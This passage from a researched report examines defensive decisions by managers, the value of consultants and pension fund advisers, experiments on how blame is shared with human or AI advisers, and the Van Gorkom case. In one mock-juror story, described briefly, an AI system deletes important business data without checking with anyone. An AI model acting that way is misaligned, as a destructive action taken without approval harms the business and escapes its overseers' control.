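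The managers were not a random sample. The head of the administration's training academy emailed the most senior ones and asked them to pass the invitation down, level by level. About 20,000 managers there supervise staff, but Artinger and colleagues estimate that only 1,500 to 2,700 of them received the invitation. The researchers think the true figure is higher than 2.5 in 10, because superiors who expected embarrassing answers may not have forwarded the invitation and people tend to under-report behaviour that reflects badly on them. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation had made no defensive decisions, the average among those who received it would be between 0.9 and 1.6 in 10.

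The question's wording could have inflated the answers, though. A head of IT might buy from the vendor they think best and also feel relieved that nobody will criticise the choice. That purchase is arguably partly defensive, but the employer loses nothing by it.

The managers also gave 298 usable examples, and few of them resemble the story about IBM. In 35%, the manager wanted to avoid a conflict, usually with colleagues or subordinates. One kept a senior colleague on a team that the colleague was damaging, and parts of the team's service stalled for 16 months. In another 19%, the manager gave in to superiors, for example by hiring an internal candidate over a better one from outside. Only one published example involves a supplier, an IT support firm whose service was very bad. The manager kept it because nobody made the effort to find another, which is inertia more than fear of blame. So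 managers evidently put themselves first fairly often, but these answers don't show how often they do it by overpaying a famous vendor.

Managers who described their teams as quick to look for a culprit reported more defensive decisions. The correlation between a constructive attitude to failure and the number of defensive decisions was −0.31, so differences in this attitude account for about 10% of the variation in that number between managers. This fits the two-vendor example, where the manager mostly feared how superiors would treat a failure. But the same people rated their teams and counted their decisions in one sitting, so an unhappy manager may have described both too negatively. The researchers' statistical check for this problem covered the attitude questions but not the count of decisions. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a team that makes many bad decisions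 may start looking for culprits.

Scrutiny by politicians does not appear to make public servants more defensive. Many managers named politics as a cause of defensive decisions, but the 327 whose work elected politicians directly influence reported no more of them than the rest. Artinger and colleagues suspect that managers were using politics as a scapegoat. Managers in companies may have more to fear, however, because they are usually easier to dismiss than public servants.

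Among managers who suggested a remedy, 49% wanted more information or more resources, but Artinger and colleagues traced only 3% of the examples to a lack of information. They think the examples are the better guide. If they are right, better analysis alone, including analysis from AI, would remove few defensive decisions.

Later studies addressed some of the survey's weaknesses. Marx-Fleck, Junker, Artinger and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive decision making*, surveyed 153 employees twice, so a passing bad mood is less likely to explain the results. Employees who feared for their jobs made more defensive decisions, and employees made fewer on teams with *psychological safety*, a shared belief that the team won't punish its members for taking risks or admitting mistakes.

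The best evidence on cause and effect comes from *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers read imagined scenarios that differed in how safe the team was and how authentic its leader was, roughly meaning open and true to stated values. They decided more defensively when both were low. An authentic leader made up for an unsafe team but made no difference when the team was already safe. Because the researchers set these conditions, the managers' decisions could not have caused them. But the managers had nothing at stake, so they may have been braver than they would be in a real case.

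The same researchers put the cost of defensive decisions in missed opportunities at 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue. They call this a first estimate, and the wide range of estimates in medicine is a reason for caution. The 2018 survey paper cites a figure of 30% of American health spending for defensive decisions, while Marx-Fleck and colleagues cite 2–3% for tests and procedures that doctors order for fear of being sued. The definitions differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a tenfold gap.

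### What Belgian companies got from consultants

Consultancies rarely disclose their clients, so Bijnens and colleagues used Belgian tax records, in which firms must report their annual sales to each business customer. From the reports for 2002 to 2023, they identified payments to ten large strategy consultancies. They excluded Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which earn most of their money from audit and tax work, so the results don't apply to firms like the one that refunded the Australian government.

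The median consulting client had about 90 employees, while the median for other firms was two or three. Both the most and the least profitable firms were more likely to hire consultants than those in between, which suggests that some were trying to catch up and others to stay ahead. More than 70% of engagements ended within a year. Companies that began a major engagement spent an average of about €600,000 in the first year, or 3% of payroll.

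To estimate how the clients would have done without this spending, the researchers compared 296 companies whose spending on consultants had suddenly jumped with firms in the same broad sector that had never hired any of the ten consultancies. They weighted the comparison firms so that their average past productivity growth matched the clients'. For example, if the clients' productivity had grown by 2% a year for four years, while one comparison firm's had grown by 1% and another's by 3%, an equal mix of the two would match the clients. The researchers treated any later gap between the clients and this weighted average as a possible effect of consulting.

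| Average over the five years from the engagement | Clients compared with the artificial company | Range consistent with the data (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +3.6% | 0% to +7% |
| Revenue per worker | +5.8% | +1% to +11% |
| Average wage | +2.7% | +1.5% to +4% |
| Employment | −2.4% | −7% to +2% |
| Revenue | +1.3% | −6% to +8% |
| Output for given labour and capital | +0.6% | −2% to +3% |
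| Profit margin (percentage points) | −0.7 | −1.7 to +0.3 |

Clients produced more value added (sales minus spending on materials and services) per worker, and the gain grew over time even though most of the consultants had left. This is the best available sign that expensive consultants, or whatever else a company does while they are there, have lasting benefits.

It is less clear that the owners, who paid the fees, gained. The average profit margin after fees was, if anything, lower, although total profit could have risen with revenue. Wages rose by three-quarters as much as value added per worker, whereas earlier research suggests that workers usually get about a tenth of such a gain. Bijnens and colleagues therefore think the clients may have shifted towards better-paid, more skilled staff, which would raise output per worker even if the advice were worthless. They chose not to calculate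 a return on the fees.

The Belgian companies chose whether and when to hire consultants, so they may have differed from other companies in ways that a randomised test would have left to chance. A new chief executive who has decided to reorganise may hire a consultancy to help, and the reorganisation might have raised productivity anyway. The artificial company had the same past, but not necessarily the same plans. Researchers usually check whether both groups were on the same path beforehand, but that check is useless here because the method forces the paths to match. Bijnens and colleagues accept that their figures probably mix the effect of consulting with the effect of being the kind of company that was about to change. They also kept only firms that survived the full nine years, so the results leave out any company that hired consultants and then collapsed during that period.

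Bijnens and colleagues cite two randomised trials from outside Belgium, in which consulting raised productivity by 17% in India and by about 27% in Mexico. Advice can work, but those companies probably had simpler things to fix than Belgian ones, and neither trial shows whether a famous adviser is better than a cheap one. The Belgian study doesn't either, because its comparison firms had never paid any of the ten consultancies but could have hired a cheaper one, or Deloitte.

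Bijnens and colleagues also asked 37 consultants and 70 academics whether consultants mainly lend legitimacy to tough decisions that managers want to take anyway. They found that 64% of the academics and 52% of the consultants agreed. About half the academics and 79% of the consultants also agreed that consultants raise productivity, so many respondents must have believed both.

Productivity can rise after a company hires consultants even if they contributed no new ideas. Suppose a company with 200 employees has seven whose work adds nothing to its value added of €20 million. If it cuts those jobs, value added per worker rises from €100,000 to about €103,600, or 3.6%. The tax records would look the same whether the consultants identified the seven jobs or the chief executive had already chosen them and needed a famous name to get the cuts past the works council.

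Smaller and less productive clients gained more, as one would expect if consultants pass on good practice to firms that lack it. Among larger clients, revenue seems to have fallen relative to the comparison group. The protection theory also predicts worse purchases at large companies, because their managers tend to own the smallest share of the money they spend. But large companies may have had less to learn.

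### Pension funds and the firms they hire

Pension funds offer a much cleaner test, because a fund hires an investment firm for one main purpose, and anyone can measure the result. Trustees or company treasurers choose the firm with other people's money, often on a consultant's advice. Their cheap alternative is an index fund, which holds the whole market. Researchers can also look up the later returns of firms that a pension fund rejected or fired, which they can't do for a payroll system that a company didn't buy.

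*The Structure and Performance of the Money Management Industry* (Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) describes a treasurer's office in much the same position as the manager in the two-vendor example. An index fund would leave the office little to do, and it would be blamed for bad results if it managed the money itself. So it hires outside managers, and consultants to pick them. If a manager does badly, the office can switch to one who has done well recently and promise better results.

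The money managers in the study ran 769 share portfolios for pension funds from 1983 to 1989. The average portfolio earned 17.7% a year before fees, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, earned 19.0%. Weighted by size, the portfolios trailed the index by 2.6 percentage points. Fees were about half a percent a year. On a $1 billion fund, a shortfall of 1.3 points plus fees comes to about $18 million a year, less whatever an index fund would have charged.

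The shortfall was measured over only seven years and was borderline significant by the strictest test. But Lakonishok and colleagues cite studies covering 1966 to 1983 that found pension funds trailing by 1.1 to 1.5 points a year. In their own data, a fund's return in one year was also a poor predictor of its return the next. On average, the best quarter of funds in a given year earned 25.5% and the worst quarter earned 5.5%. The following year, the same two groups earned 17.6% and 18.5%.

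Pension funds nevertheless chased good records. Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, studied 3,400 plan sponsors, the organisations that run pension schemes and similar funds, between 1994 and 2003. The sponsors hired firms that had recently beaten the market by a wide margin, and those firms then stopped beating it. In LeCompte's summary of an earlier version of the paper, managers of American shares had excess returns of 12.0% before hiring and 0.7% after. Goyal and Wahal also found that sponsors who fired one firm and hired another would have done just as well if they had kept the firm they fired.

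Consultants didn't pick better-performing funds. *Picking winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) used surveys from 1999 to 2011 in which consultants with about 90% of the market named the American share funds they recommended. The recommendations depended more on impressions, such as how well a firm seemed to be run, than on past returns. A fund that gained recommendations from a third of the consultants grew by about 10%, or $0.8 billion, within a year. Yet the recommended funds earned about one percentage point a year less than the others when every fund counted equally, and there was no significant difference when funds were weighted by size. Fund size seems to explain the whole gap, because the recommended funds were larger and larger funds tended to do worse. CFA Institute's *Picking Winners* (2017), a digest of the version published in 2016, repeats the conclusion that there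 is no evidence the recommendations add value.

The researchers could see only how many consultants recommended a firm's funds, so they couldn't tell whether a few consultants were much better than the rest. They also looked only at American shares. Consultants advise on other things too, such as how much to invest in shares, and that advice may be worth paying for.

Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that trustees may pay for recommendations that don't raise returns because consultants shield them from criticism. They cite evidence that the sponsors most sensitive to bad headlines are the most likely to use consultants, and that sponsors follow consultants' recommendations over their own expectations of how a fund will do. Following a consultant against their own expectations comes close to a defensive decision, but amateur trustees may sincerely believe that the consultant knows better. Many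 trustees are amateurs, and British law requires them to take advice. Larger sponsors, which can afford their own experts, use consultants less.

Trustees may also honestly overrate the advice because they believe consultants' advertising. Consultants demand full performance records from fund managers but don't publish their own past recommendations. In *Virtual reality?*, Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used unpublished data from consultants and the British regulator. They found no evidence for the large gains that consultants advertise, and traced the exaggeration to several practices behind the consultants' claims.

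Personal ties may also influence vendor choice, a possibility neither view covers. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2024) found that sponsors were more likely to hire firms with which they had connections. Connections had about as strong an effect as past performance, but the connected firms did no better afterwards. In a 2020 version of the paper, which covered $1.6 trillion of hiring decisions, the chosen firms did significantly worse than those the sponsors could have chosen instead.

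Software buyers may not do as badly as pension funds. Thousands of professionals compete to find underpriced shares, so hardly any investment firm stays ahead for long, and there may be little lasting quality for a pension fund to buy. A payroll vendor with good engineers this year, by contrast, will probably have good engineers next year. Still, the pension studies show that buyers in a market can keep paying for decades for a service that adds nothing measurable, even with well-paid advisers at every step.

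### Telling cover from quality

If the protection theory is right, people spending their own money should mostly refuse to pay a premium. Lakonishok and colleagues compared pension funds with mutual funds, which individuals buy for themselves. From 1971 to 1980, 74% of pension funds' share portfolios did worse than the S&P 500, compared with 42% of share-based mutual funds. This seems to support the protection theory, although mutual funds held more shares in small companies, which may explain some of the difference. But the individuals also passed up cheap index funds, even though nobody would have fired them for buying one. They paid fees of 0.7% to 1% a year, more than pension funds did, for managers who on some estimates still trailed a suitable benchmark. So some of the premium that pension funds appear to pay for protection probably reflects misplaced faith in experts.

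The evidence on results differs by market. Pension funds got nothing extra from the firms they preferred, as the protection theory predicts. Belgian companies that hired consultants became more productive, which supports the view that consultants are worth hiring, but they showed no visible gain in profit, which an owner would need to justify the price. In the experiment with 315 managers, people chose less defensively when they expected others to forgive a failure, as predicted.

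The German survey comes closest to asking managers anonymously whether they bought the vendor they thought best. If purchases are like their other important decisions, managers did so about three times in four. That is far from the popular saying about IBM, which implies that everyone buys out of fear, but it would still mean that about a quarter of purchases went to a vendor the manager thought was second best.

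Researchers could get better data from tender files if a public body kept every bid and price, the score each evaluator gave in private before the evaluators met, and a record of how the project went. They could then count how often the evaluators' own favourite lost to a more famous bidder, and check whether the famous bidder's projects failed less often. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between the 10% and 15% failure rates in the two-vendor example, they would need about 700 projects with each vendor. A single company buys far too few payroll systems to detect such a gap, which is partly why a board can't catch a manager who overpays for reliability, and why an honest manager can't prove that the reliability was real.

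Researchers could test the protection theory by linking the Belgian tax records to data on who owns each company. If the theory is right, manager-run companies should hire the ten consultancies more often than owner-run companies of the same size, sector and productivity. If the advice is worth its price, both groups should hire them equally often.

An experiment could go further by hiding the adviser's name. A large company could give its managers a budget for outside advice and tell a random half of them that the board would see the analysis but not who wrote it. Managers who wanted good analysis would pick the same advisers either way, while those who wanted protection from blame would stop paying extra for a famous name. Lower demand for famous advisers wouldn't prove that the money had been wasted, because a respected name can also settle an expensive dispute within the company. Researchers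 would therefore have to look separately at decisions that nobody in the company opposed. If managers paid extra for famous advisers on those decisions only when the board could see the name, the most likely remaining reason would be protection from blame.

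## Experiments on whether blame moves to an adviser or a machine

A manager who chooses a famous vendor for protection expects less blame from superiors if the choice fails. Company records can't show whether this works, because they don't record how much blame a manager avoided. Experimenters can measure the difference by varying who makes a decision and letting people pay to punish someone for it. Many of them use "responsibility" for what this report calls a share of the blame.

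### Handing the choice to a person or to a die

Bartling and Fischbacher ran such an experiment with students in Zurich. In each group of four, one player decided how to divide 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs. The fair split gave everyone 5 points. The unfair split gave 9 points to the chooser, 9 to a second player and 1 to each of two recipients. In the main version, the chooser could also hand the decision to the second player, who then had to make it. Both of them earned more from the unfair split and had the same information, so the usual business reasons for handing over a decision didn't apply.

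After the split, one randomly chosen recipient could give up 1 point to take up to 7 points from the other players. Recipients paid to punish and got no money back, so their punishment is stronger evidence of blame than a questionnaire answer. In another version, the chooser could hand the decision to a computerised die instead of a person. The die picked the unfair split 40% of the time, as often as the human delegates in the main version.

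| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the chooser | Points taken from the second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser picked it, and could have handed over to a person | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| Chooser handed over to a person, who picked it | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| Chooser picked it, and could have handed over to a die | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| Chooser handed over to a die, which came up unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

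Choosers who handed the decision to a person escaped about 70% of the punishment for the same result. Handing it over also earned them the most on average. Choosers kept an average of 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 points when they picked the unfair split themselves and about 4.8 when they picked the fair one. Those who handed the decision over kept 7.69 points when the result was the unfair split (40% of the time) and 4.76 when it was the fair one (60% of the time), for an average of 5.93.

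Choosers seem to have expected recipients to punish mainly the delegate. When recipients could not punish anyone, 6 of 35 choosers (17%) delegated the decision, compared with 20 of 36 (56%) when recipients could. Some players repeated the game ten times with changing partners, and the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Recipients did not grow more suspicious and kept punishing mainly the delegate.

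In another version, the chooser could not pick the unfair split directly, so handing over the decision was the only way to get it. Recipients could easily have worked out what the chooser wanted, but they took only 1.53 points from the chooser, not significantly more than the 1.31 in the main version. Bartling and Fischbacher also cite a 2011 experiment by Lucas Coffman, in which one player could take money from a go-between who would otherwise have shared it with a recipient. An observer punished that player less than one who kept the money directly, even when the go-between had nothing left to share. The go-between's position is then fairly close to that of a consultant who writes the report the chief executive asked for.

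The experiment differs from a vendor purchase in two ways. The delegate made the decision, which a consultant seldom does, and everyone knew the result of each split in advance, so luck played no part. When a purchase fails, superiors have to judge whether the manager chose badly or was unlucky, and advice may excuse a manager more in that situation than it excuses plain greed.

The die is more relevant to AI, because neither a die nor an AI can be punished. It protected choosers much less than a person did. They still lost 2.98 points, or 64% of what they lost for picking the unfair split themselves. The table also shows that with a human delegate, punishment moved from one player to the other and the total stayed about the same. With the die, the total fell by about a quarter, which is a small version of Davies's accountability sink.

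To explain the pattern, Bartling and Fischbacher proposed that blame is divided in proportion to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. In the main version, given how the players really behaved, the chance of an unfair split was about 39% before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the delegate's choice raised it from 40% to 100%, so by this rule the delegate deserves about 98% of the blame. In fact, about a quarter of the points that recipients deducted came from the chooser, so they evidently blamed people for passing on the decision. The rule still explained differences in punishment better than a dislike of inequality or of unkind intentions did.

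The rule counts only increases in probability caused by people, so someone who leaves the choice to a die keeps all the blame. Suppose superiors think a manager would have had a 20% chance of buying from vendor B without advice, and that an AI system's recommendation raised it to 90%. If superiors see the system as they would see a person, the manager's signature adds only the last 10 of the 80 percentage points, so the manager gets an eighth of the blame. If they see it as a die, the manager gets all of it.

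### Managers with an excuse on offer

In 2016, Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham published evidence that people pass choices to others to avoid responsibility for them. Building on this work, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch proposed in *Managerial advice-taking* (2023) that managers share responsibility only with an adviser whom their superiors would accept as someone to blame. They tested the idea on 143 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, each of whom had a budget and at least one subordinate.

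The managers imagined running a business that makes walking aids. They received a forecast of next year's sales, which they could adjust before setting production. The forecast came from a human marketing expert for some managers and from an AI system specialised in forecasting for others. Every manager got the same forecast. It was deliberately bad, made with a method that doesn't suit sales that grow every year, so a manager who cared only about accuracy had good reason to change it.

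If the final forecast missed by more than 10%, the management board would question the manager's competence and demand a written justification. In half of the conditions, managers who left the adviser's forecast unchanged would not have to justify anything, however wrong the forecast was.

| | Average change to a human expert's forecast | Average change to an AI system's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No excuse available | 5.1% | 5.2% |
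| Leaving the forecast alone excuses the manager | 2.8% | 6.0% |

With a human expert, the excuse roughly halved the changes managers made. It had no such effect with an AI system, although the rule excused managers in the same way. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers can't be sure their superiors would blame an algorithm. That may well be true at work, but the instructions in this experiment guaranteed the excuse, so the managers may not have thought of an AI system as something that can take the blame.

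The result is weaker than it looks in the table. Among the managers who had an excuse, only 23 had a human expert and 33 had an AI system. The difference in the excuse's effect between the expert and the AI system narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Aschauer and colleagues also dropped 82 of the original 225 managers for failing questions about the instructions. The groups with the excuse ended up much smaller than the others, probably because the extra rule confused more people, so the managers who remained may not have been typical.

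The managers' real stakes were also tiny. Among managers who had a human expert, those with an excuse ended up with forecasts about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than those without one. On sales of about 250,000 walking aids, that would have cost the imaginary company roughly €180,000, but it cost the manager only about 4 cents of real pay. Managers with the excuse also didn't have to write 200 characters.

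There is a hint that the result could change as AI systems do. Managers who felt at ease interacting with the AI system changed its forecast by 4.5% when they had the excuse, compared with 6.9% among those who didn't. The groups were very small, but today's systems can converse and defend a recommendation at length, which the narrow forecasting system in the experiment could not do. Aschauer and colleagues also mention earlier research in which people who expected to have to justify their travel arrangements preferred to leave them to a software agent. So people do sometimes use machines to avoid blame, at least for small decisions.

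### How observers treat people who followed a machine

Managers may be wrong about what their superiors will accept, so how people actually judge others matters too. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested this with real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice to take the selfish or the generous option, written by another participant or by GPT-4, a 2023 language model. A nationally representative sample of 633 Americans then learned what these people had chosen and what kind of advice they had received. The evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took 3 from the person they were judging.

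Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing someone who had been selfish without any advice, 4.35 points if the person had followed selfish advice from a human, and 4.33 if the advice came from the AI. Selfish advice therefore reduced punishment by about 20%, whether it came from a human or the AI. The experiment was large enough that its data are hard to reconcile with a gap of more than about a third of a point between human and AI advice.

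In a study by Leib and colleagues, evaluators thought selfish people were more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's, but didn't punish them more. A manager who could lose their job would presumably care more about the punishment than about how responsible others thought they were.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the same shift in opinions in four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. In the story, an investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but not who had caused it. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the teammate's) to 100 (all the employee's). In some experiments they judged someone else, and in others they imagined being the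 employee.

| What went wrong, and who was judging | Employee's share with a human teammate | Employee's share with an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending, judging oneself | 41 | 48 |
| Loans that customers couldn't afford, judging oneself | 48 | 59 |
| Discriminatory lending, judging oneself (repeat) | 45 | 56 |
| Discriminatory lending, judging someone else | 55 | 64 |
| Falsified customer finances, judging someone else | 51 | 65 |
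| Wrong file numbers, judging someone else | 54 | 65 |

In every case, participants assigned the employee more of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues call this *AI-induced human responsibility*. They attribute it mainly to autonomy, because participants saw the AI as following instructions and the person as free to question them. Differences in perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured them. Beliefs about whether the AI had a mind didn't explain the effect.

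Observers who judged someone else still gave the AI about 35 out of 100 points of responsibility, compared with 45 to 49 for a human teammate. But participants could divide responsibility only between the employee and the AI, so whatever they did not give the employee went to the AI. Many real cases also involve the company that supplied the system, and observers might prefer to blame that company. The experiments were not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not published their analysis plan beforehand. Participants also had nothing at stake, so people who said they would take the blame themselves may be less willing to do so when their own jobs are at risk.

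### An AI tool and an AI colleague

Some companies now give AI agents names, job descriptions and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper by researchers at Boston University and BCG's research institute, is the source of the earlier finding that managers check an "AI employee" less carefully. Its experiment also measured whom the managers held accountable.

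Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. 31% said their leaders describe AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. About a week later, 813 of the managers completed an experiment and passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to check up to five job descriptions or budgets that contained deliberate errors. The experiment varied only the supposed author of the documents, which was an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee.

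Afterwards, managers divided 100 points of accountability. Those who had read about an AI tool gave themselves 59 on average, their team 21 and the AI system 14. Across all 813 managers, calling the AI an employee made no significant difference to this split or to any other main result.

The effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts. In that group, managers who read about an AI tool gave themselves 51 points and the AI 19. Those who read about an AI employee gave themselves about 9 fewer and the AI about 8 more. They were also less accurate at finding errors. Their score, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of flagged items that were really errors, was about 0.07 below the tool group's 0.44, which is the 16% drop reported earlier. They asked for another review 72% of the time, compared with 50% in the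 tool group, even though an unnecessary request cost them money.

A manager interviewed for the study gave an explanation that fits this pattern. Nobody would penalise the AI for a mistake, the manager said, but "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Wiles and colleagues call the result an *accountability wedge*. Managers feel less accountable, but their superiors can still only punish a person. Wiles told PYMNTS that if an agent does something wrong, its human owner will have to answer for it. A manager in this position may check the AI's work less and still take the blame, and so become a moral crumple zone.

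There are two reasons to be careful with this finding. First, if 23% of the managers in the experiment had AI agents on their charts, the finding rests on only about 190 people, or some 60 for each version of the story. Second, the versions differ in more than a label. Managers who read about the tool were told that they had used it themselves to draft the documents, so they may have checked more carefully because the work seemed to be their own. However, managers checked the human employee's documents no less well than the tool's, even though that employee had also written them in the manager's place, which weakens this explanation.

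Nyilasy and colleagues found that people took more responsibility when they worked with an AI teammate than with a human one. Wiles and colleagues found that people took less responsibility when an AI was described as an employee rather than a tool. These findings are compatible, because an AI usually gets less blame than a human colleague would, but more when it is described as a colleague, at least where managers are used to treating it as one. A company that wants its managers to feel accountable therefore has a reason to call the system a tool, though managers who want to avoid blame have a reason not to.

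### When nobody can blame the machine

Participants in these experiments could assign an AI system as much of the blame as they liked. Superiors and courts can't penalize an AI system, so either someone else is held responsible or no one is. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these happens, using 199 Americans as mock jurors.

Each participant judged two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or the loss of a business's data. They divided fault between the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that provided it (the deployer) and the AI system. Of the 190 who understood both stories well enough, 36% gave the AI system some fault in at least one. This was much more common in the two stories where the deployer had helped cause the harm. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for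 the lost data because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Others blamed the AI a little but thought the deployer should have taught it better.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three people who had started with the same figures for the leaked manuscript show how differently they reacted:

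| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One spread it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved it to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

How much blame "leaked" depends on where one thinks it should have gone. If the deployer should absorb all the AI's fault, some of it leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), and to the user in 48. If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, the victim or the user got more than their proportional share in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), and the user did so in 16.

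This is the most relevant figure because a manager who asks an AI system for advice is its user. But the stories were about accidents, not bad purchases, and the victims were not the users' employers. A manager could be in a worse position than those users, because the manager is present when the company assigns blame and the supplier is not.

In a last round, some participants learned about American rules under which a small change in fault can make a victim lose all compensation, or make one defendant pay for everything. An on-screen calculator showed what each allocation would cost. Few participants moved the fault across such a threshold, and those who did gave reasons other than these consequences. People's judgments of fault seem fairly stable once formed, so a manager may find it hard to argue superiors out of theirs after a failure.

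### What a manager could expect

None of these experiments asked superiors to judge a subordinate who had made a failed purchase. Aschauer and colleagues and Wiles and colleagues studied managers thinking about their own decisions. Leib and colleagues used members of the public, who had no working relationship with the people they punished. When Nyilasy and colleagues presented the same case of discriminatory lending to observers and to people imagining that they were the employee, observers gave the employee 64 points of blame out of 100, while those imagining themselves in the role accepted 56. So managers who rely on an AI system for cover may overestimate how much of it they will get.

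Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, reports that managers in Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) are also split and say it is unclear whom to hold responsible when an AI system with more autonomy fails. This uncertainty makes AI less useful as protection from blame, because managers can choose a safe option only if they can predict what others will consider safe.

It also matters whether the manager followed the advice or overrode it. Evaluators in the experiment by Leib and colleagues spent 6.12 points punishing people who had been selfish after advice to be generous, 13% more than they spent on people who had been selfish without advice. Again, it made no difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. People who were generous after selfish advice also lost slightly more than people who were generous without advice, though the punishment was small in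 both cases. These results fit the idea that ignoring a recommendation makes a decision harder to defend, but the penalty was much smaller than in the earlier example, where overriding the AI system raised the chance of dismissal fivefold.

The two-vendor example gives a sense of whether effects of this size could change a purchase. In that example, the manager faces a 50% chance of dismissal if the unknown vendor, B, fails, and expects to gain €4,000 from buying the famous one, A. The table assumes that the chance of dismissal falls by the same proportion as the punishment did in the experiments. Its last column uses the case in which an AI system's analysis showed that B fails only 10% of the time.

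| How the manager came to buy B | Punishment avoided in the experiment | Chance of dismissal if B fails | Manager's expected gain if B fails 15% of the time | Manager's expected gain if B fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose B alone | – | 50% | −€20,000 | −€9,000 |
| Followed a person's or an AI's advice | 20% | 40% | −€14,000 | −€5,000 |
| Left the choice to a die | 36% | 32% | −€9,000 | −€2,000 |
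| Left the choice to another person | 69% | 15% | €1,000 | €5,000 |

These figures show only rough sizes, because they treat laboratory points as chances of dismissal. But the effect of advice is far too small to change the purchase, whoever gives it. An extra penalty for overriding the advice would add little, because a 13% increase in the chance of dismissal after a failure with A would cost the manager only about €500. The effect could be larger at a firm like the recruiting director's, where colleagues ask anyone who disagrees with the system to explain why, a custom that the public in the experiment by Leib and colleagues did not have.

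B is the manager's better option only if the better analysis is combined with leaving the choice to someone else. An AI system that made the choice itself would have the same effect if superiors saw it as they would see a colleague. If they saw it as a die, the manager would still buy A. Almost two-thirds of the mock jurors assigned the AI system no fault, which is closer to treating it as a die than as a colleague.

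## What the law requires of the person who decides

The mock jurors had to work out who was at fault after the harm was done. Company law and financial regulation settle part of that question before the outcome is known, by making particular people answer for particular choices. Supporters expect such rules to make those people more careful, while critics expect them mostly to make people collect documents.

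### The sale of Trans Union

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have had the most to say about what directors owe shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) frightened directors more than any other case.

Trans Union leased railway cars. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was close to retirement, proposed selling the company to the takeover specialist Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, or $690 million. The shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had based the $55 on how much debt the company's cash flow could repay, and nobody had calculated what the company was worth. Pritzker agreed to the price and wanted the board's answer within three days.

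Van Gorkom called a board meeting for Saturday 20 September without telling most of the directors why. They heard him speak for 20 minutes, had no documents in front of them, and approved the sale after about two hours. That evening he signed the agreement, which neither he nor any other director had read, at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago opera season.

Shareholders sued. Delaware courts usually leave business decisions alone under the *business judgment rule*, which presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. Nobody accused these directors of fraud or self-dealing, but the court held that they had lost the rule's protection because they had been grossly negligent in informing themselves. It made them liable for the amount by which the fair value of the shares exceeded $55, which would have come to about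 $12.5 million for every dollar of difference. The case later settled for $23.5 million. The directors' insurance covered about $10 million, and the Pritzkers paid most of the rest.

The directors had some good arguments. Justice McNeilly, dissenting in the Delaware Supreme Court, pointed out that the five outside directors had 78 years' experience as chief executives between them, and that one had taken part in more than 30 takeovers. After the agreement, the investment bank Salomon Brothers drew up a list of over 150 possible buyers, and none made a firm offer above $55. Holders of about 70% of the shares voted for the sale, and holders of 7% voted against. The price may well have been good, but the search for a better one was not a fair test, because one serious candidate, General Electric's finance arm, refused to bid unless Trans Union first got out of its agreement with Pritzker.

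The majority judged the directors by how they had made the decision. Lerner and Tetlock found this kind of accountability most likely to improve thinking, but here the directors faced questions years too late for it to help.

Trans Union had also hired a famous consultancy, the Boston Consulting Group. It had spent 18 months studying the company's subsidiaries, had reported to the board a month earlier, and had sent a consultant to two of the meetings with Pritzker. This did not protect the directors, because nobody had asked the consultants to value the whole company. The majority held that a report protects directors only if it is relevant to their decision and their reliance on it is "good faith, not blind". By that standard, a consultancy's reputation doesn't protect directors on a question it didn't study.

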